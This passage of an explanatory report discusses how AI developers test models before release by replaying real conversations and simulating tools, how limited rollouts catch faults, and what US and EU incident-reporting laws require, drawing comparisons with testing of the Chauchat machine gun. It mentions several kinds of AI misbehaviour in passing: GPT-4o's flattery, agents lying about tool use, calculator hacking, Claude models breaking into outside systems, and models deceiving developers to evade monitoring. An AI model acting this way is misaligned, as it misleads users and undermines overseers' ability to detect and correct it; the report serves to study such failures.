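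The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to run the model, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. They had carefully copied what users typed, but the system they tested differed from the one OpenAI released, a problem that also misled the inspectors of the American Chauchat.

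This is fairly good news for the method, because a company can copy its own software more easily than it can predict its users. It may be less encouraging for outside testers, who can't see that software.

Outdated conversations mattered less here, but the four models were closely related and people used them in similar ways. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may partly explain this. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a longer period.

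### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model is an agent. An agent may call hundreds of tools in one task, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would be more realistic, but the model could delete something or leak a secret, which is the sort of harm the test is supposed to predict.

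OpenAI's researchers used a second model to simulate the tools. When the agent asked to read a file, for example, the simulator made up a plausible response. The researchers gave the simulator the original conversation with its real tool results, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

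The test of realism used a judge based on GPT-5.4, which saw the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time without the extra help and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

That is a large improvement, but it shows only that this judge could not tell the difference. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so the judge may have shared the simulator's blind spots. A better check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, the rates roughly matched the real ones. They already knew how this model behaved, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast for a new model would be.

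The simulator also has the least information when the new agent tries something the old one never did. It can copy the old results for tool calls that both agents make, but it has to guess the results of any others. Those guesses matter most because new kinds of misbehaviour are likely to begin with actions the old agent never took.

### Testing without the private data

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's conversations, but they can replay chats from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

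OpenAI tested this substitute by having three of its models answer messages from 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9 percent of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is better than one might expect from such old chats, but an outsider with only WildChat would still often pick the wrong model.

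*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a problem has become twice as common. Forecasts for six agent behaviours, such as lying about tools, had errors about 37 times as large as the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations have only one or two user messages, and some are just a greeting, so they can't show much about agents or about the long conversations in which some chatbots become more dangerous.

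Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it, the average error on dishonest behaviours rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for one of these behaviours, hiding uncertainty. This makes sense, since a grader can hardly tell that a model was uncertain without seeing its reasoning.

The public data does allow outsiders to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that probes models with invented conversations, and the two rankings of those models were nearly identical. The researchers don't know whether both methods detect a general quality that makes a model safer everywhere, or whether Petri's scores, which are meant to reflect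 serious misbehaviour such as deception, depend largely on ordinary mistakes.

They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Agreement with Anthropic's tool is better evidence against bias.

OpenAI could measure WildChat's errors only because it could compare WildChat with its private conversations. An outsider who uses WildChat to test another company's model can't make that comparison, and WildChat may suit OpenAI's models best because its conversations were with them. Other companies could run the same comparison on their own traffic and publish the errors without releasing anybody's conversations. Until they do, the best forecasts of how a model will behave will come from the company that wants to release it. American law keeps a weapon's manufacturer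 out of the operational test, but no comparable rule governs OpenAI's forecasts.

### What replayed conversations leave out

Deployment simulation would also fall short of the American definition of an operational test because nobody reacts to the new model's answers. The real user replied to the old model, and the simulation stops before a user can respond to the new one, even if the new one is more flattering or more willing to keep a troubled person talking. The researchers say that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their early forecasts. But emotional reliance, which presumably builds up over many replies, turned out to be three times as common as they had forecast, and the missing user reactions may be part of the reason.

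The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since the law excludes simulation to stop an army from approving a weapon nobody has fired. Here the real model writes the answers and only the setting is reconstructed, which is more like firing a real gun in a good copy of a trench.

Past conversations also can't contain uses that the new model will make possible. If it is the first model that can manage somebody's finances for a month, recent traffic will include few requests to do that. Recent data helps with gradual changes, such as the growing number of people who asked ChatGPT for personal advice, but not with sudden ones. The researchers warn against assuming that their results would hold after a big change in a model's abilities.

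Even tests on realistic conversations find only the problems that researchers look for. The list of 20 behaviours doesn't include flattery itself, which OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025, although encouraging delusions and emotional reliance come close. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is meant to catch problems that aren't on the list. It found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so the researchers conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. But this assumes that the audit catches any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only real evidence for that is that it caught calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

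Ordinary traffic seldom contains the worst cases. OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophe could be much rarer than that. The researchers suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance. A gun tester could likewise fire more rounds in mud and correct the results, if he knew how much of the gun's service would be in mud. This would yield more information from the same data, but only about risks that past users have run into. Almost nobody asks ChatGPT to break into a company's network during a badly configured exercise, so replaying chats would not have prepared anyone for the incidents with Claude.

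Testers still have to invent the conditions for such cases, as Aberdeen's testers did when they kept their machine guns at −65°F for twelve hours. Few soldiers will ever fight in such cold, and the test doesn't measure how often a gun will stop in service. But it does show whether the gun can fire at that temperature. Without the test, the army would find out only when a unit needed to fire the gun in that cold. Red-teaming and hard prompts serve the same purpose for AI, and OpenAI presents deployment simulation as a supplement to them.

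Replayed conversations can show when a stress test has become too easy. None of the four models failed on OpenAI's hard prompts about extremism, but the graders found extremist content from all four in real use. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 4.6 cases per 100,000 replies.

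## Finding and repairing failures after release

Some faults will get past even good tests, so a developer also needs a way to find and repair them after release. To do this, the developer releases a new model to a small share of users and watches for trouble through logs, automated monitors and complaints. Anyone who notices a failure reports it to people who can act on it. They look for the cause, change or withdraw the model, and test the result before offering it to more users.

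A company that runs a model on its own computers can repair it very quickly after release. OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o update about five days after the rollout began, whereas French troops got stronger Chauchat magazines in late 1917, almost five years after testers had complained about the old ones. But much of that difference depends on which starting date is used. The stronger magazines arrived only about half a year after Pétain's survey in May 1917. GPT-4o's flattery also began before the April update, since the version that OpenAI restored had it too.

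### Where the process breaks down

Developers learn little from a limited release if the early users differ from later ones. Anthropic found that its unreleased Mythos model could detect severe vulnerabilities in every major web browser and operating system. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, the company then gave several organisations access so that they could secure their systems. This was a sensible way to protect software, but security engineers won't find out how a model treats a lonely teenager. Developers would learn much more from a release to a random 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, because by OpenAI's estimate that group would include about 6,300 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

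Even with the right users, a company may not notice the harm. Users may enjoy the behaviour that causes it, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. Some harm also doesn't appear in the logs. If a chatbot tells somebody with a dangerous headache to lie down, the log may show only a polite conversation in which the user thanked the chatbot at the end.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission thinks early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company learns of it. The Commission therefore wants companies to keep records before anything goes wrong. More complete records make failures easier to trace, but keeping them also means storing more of people's private conversations.

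Even when somebody notices a failure, the people who make decisions may never hear about it, as perhaps happened when OpenAI staff discussed sycophancy on Slack. Developers can also misdiagnose a failure, as Anthropic did when it first explained its models' break-ins. And if a developer retests only the wording of a dangerous request that got through, the repair will look complete even if other wordings still work.

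### How much harm a limited release prevents

Suppose that a product handles ten million conversations a day and that a new model does serious harm in one of every 100,000. The harm before the company withdraws the model is:

harmful conversations = conversations per day × share of users × failure rate × (days to notice + days to withdraw)

If a model released to all users does harm in 100 conversations a day, a company that takes four days to notice and one more to withdraw it will have allowed 500 harmful conversations. If only a random 1 percent of users get the model, there is one harmful conversation a day and the total is five.

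That hundredfold reduction depends on the company noticing the fault just as quickly with a hundredth of the evidence, which is unlikely if it relies on complaints. If one harmful conversation in ten leads to a complaint, and the company acts after ten complaints, it needs about 100 harmful conversations to notice the fault, however many people have the model. The figures in the table are for a case where people complain at once and withdrawal still takes a day.

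| Failure rate | Released to | Time to notice | Harmful conversations before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Everyone | 14 minutes | 10,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% of users | 1 day | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Everyone | 1 day | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% of users | 100 days | 101 |

Limited release reduces the harm from the common fault fiftyfold. It only halves the harm from the rare one, and the company would have to hold the model at 1 percent for more than three months. Few companies would wait that long. After a week they could expect 0.7 complaints, with about an even chance of none, and they might then release the model to everyone.

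The company can reduce the harm by investigating complaints sooner or detecting more of the failures. If it investigated the first complaint instead of waiting for ten, it would notice the rare fault after about ten harmful conversations. At 1 percent of users, that would take ten days, and the total harm would be 11 conversations instead of 101. An automated monitor that caught every case would do as well even if the company still waited for ten. Investigating the first complaint would also mean more false alarms, since people complain about many things that turn out to be harmless.

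### When a quick repair doesn't help

A company can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and it usually doesn't know who has the old one. A downloaded model is harder to recall than a Chauchat, because an army at least knows which regiments have its guns. The company also doesn't see users' conversations with the model, so it is less likely to learn of a fault. Outsiders can partly compensate by examining the model and repairing their own copies.

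European law takes account of this difference. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) banned AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, including general systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. When people get around those safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures, but only ones that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. This is realistic, but it may mean that providers have to do less to repair the models that are hardest to repair, so those models need more testing before release.

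A quick repair also helps little when the harm is permanent. Withdrawing a model can't help someone who has already died, and changing its instructions can't retrieve a leaked medical record. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Even the first failure to prevent this could be a disaster, so waiting for complaints would be reckless.

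A fault in a hosted model can reach all its users on the same day. A Chauchat with a badly cut chamber might jam while the next section's gun kept firing, but the services built on a shared model may all fail together, with nothing to fall back on. Releasing a new model to a few users first is a good remedy, provided that the company keeps the old one running for everyone else. An urgent repair can spread a new fault in the same way, so it should also go to a few users first unless the harm is too serious to allow the delay.

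### What the law requires after release

California and New York require developers to report the worst failures, but their definition of these failures excludes most of those described so far. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers a general model only if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of how many people use it.

The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

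- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, by evading control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
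- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

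New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four-part definition but allows only 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

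The European Union's rules cover more kinds of harm. Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", in the words of the AI Act quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies may sign as a way of complying, sets deadlines that run from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

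| Harm | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Companies must update unresolved reports at least every four weeks and send a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also watch media reports, social media and research papers for incidents, and tell users how to report one. Their reports must include any related patterns they find, such as near misses. Near misses could be especially useful because they are probably more common than disasters and nobody has yet been seriously harmed.

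If a flattering chatbot drove one user into a severe mental health crisis, the European code would probably require a report, but the American laws probably would not. The Claude break-ins of 2026 would probably also fall outside the American definition, because they caused no publicly known deaths or injuries and, as far as is known, the models did not deceive Anthropic when they attacked outsiders. The European code expressly includes cyberattacks.

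Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act adds duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some that identify people by their faces. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, 10 if someone dies, or two in the gravest cases, and must investigate and correct the fault. During an investigation, they must tell the authorities before making any change, including a repair, that could obscure the cause. These duties may have little effect for now because the July 2026 regulation postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor such systems after release.

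It is too early to say how well any of this works. California's first yearly summary is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028. Both will give incident figures as anonymised totals, and the individual reports are exempt from public-records laws. A low total could mean few incidents or poor detection. Anthropic's late discovery of a fourth break-in by its models is a reason to suspect poor detection. That evidence comes from one company that went looking, and a company that didn't look would have had nothing to report.

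### Learning by release

Defenders of gradual release, of whom OpenAI is the best known, argue that it teaches a company things no test can, because people keep finding uses that no tester imagined. OpenAI calls the practice iterative deployment. Defenders also argue that releasing weaker models early gives everyone time to adapt. A company that kept its work secret until it had a very powerful system would face all the surprises at once.

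Critics reply that this makes the public the test subjects. Volunteers in a medical trial learn about the risks and agree to them, and independent monitors can recommend stopping the trial. Someone who opens a chatbot may not know the model has changed, and the company that decides whether to continue also profits from continuing. People who are ill, young or isolated face the greatest risk.

Releasing a product to find its faults is easiest to justify when nobody could have foreseen the fault and the company can undo the harm. It is much harder to justify when somebody already suspects the fault. OpenAI could have found out whether its 2025 update flattered people before releasing it to hundreds of millions of users, because tests for sycophancy already existed.

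The argument also supports a smaller release than the one GPT-4o got. Once a common fault has shown up among 1 percent of users, the company learns little more by exposing the other 99 percent to it. A small release will miss rare faults, as the arithmetic shows, but better monitoring would find many of those without exposing more people.

The troop trials that France planned in 1913 would also have used soldiers as test subjects, but in peacetime, when a jammed gun rarely gets anyone killed. A company could similarly offer new models first to adults who know the models are experimental and agree to closer monitoring. Those volunteers would probably include few of the people most at risk, and it would be hard to justify recruiting somebody in a mental health crisis to find out whether a chatbot makes it worse. So the company would still have to monitor the model closely when it released it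 to everyone else.
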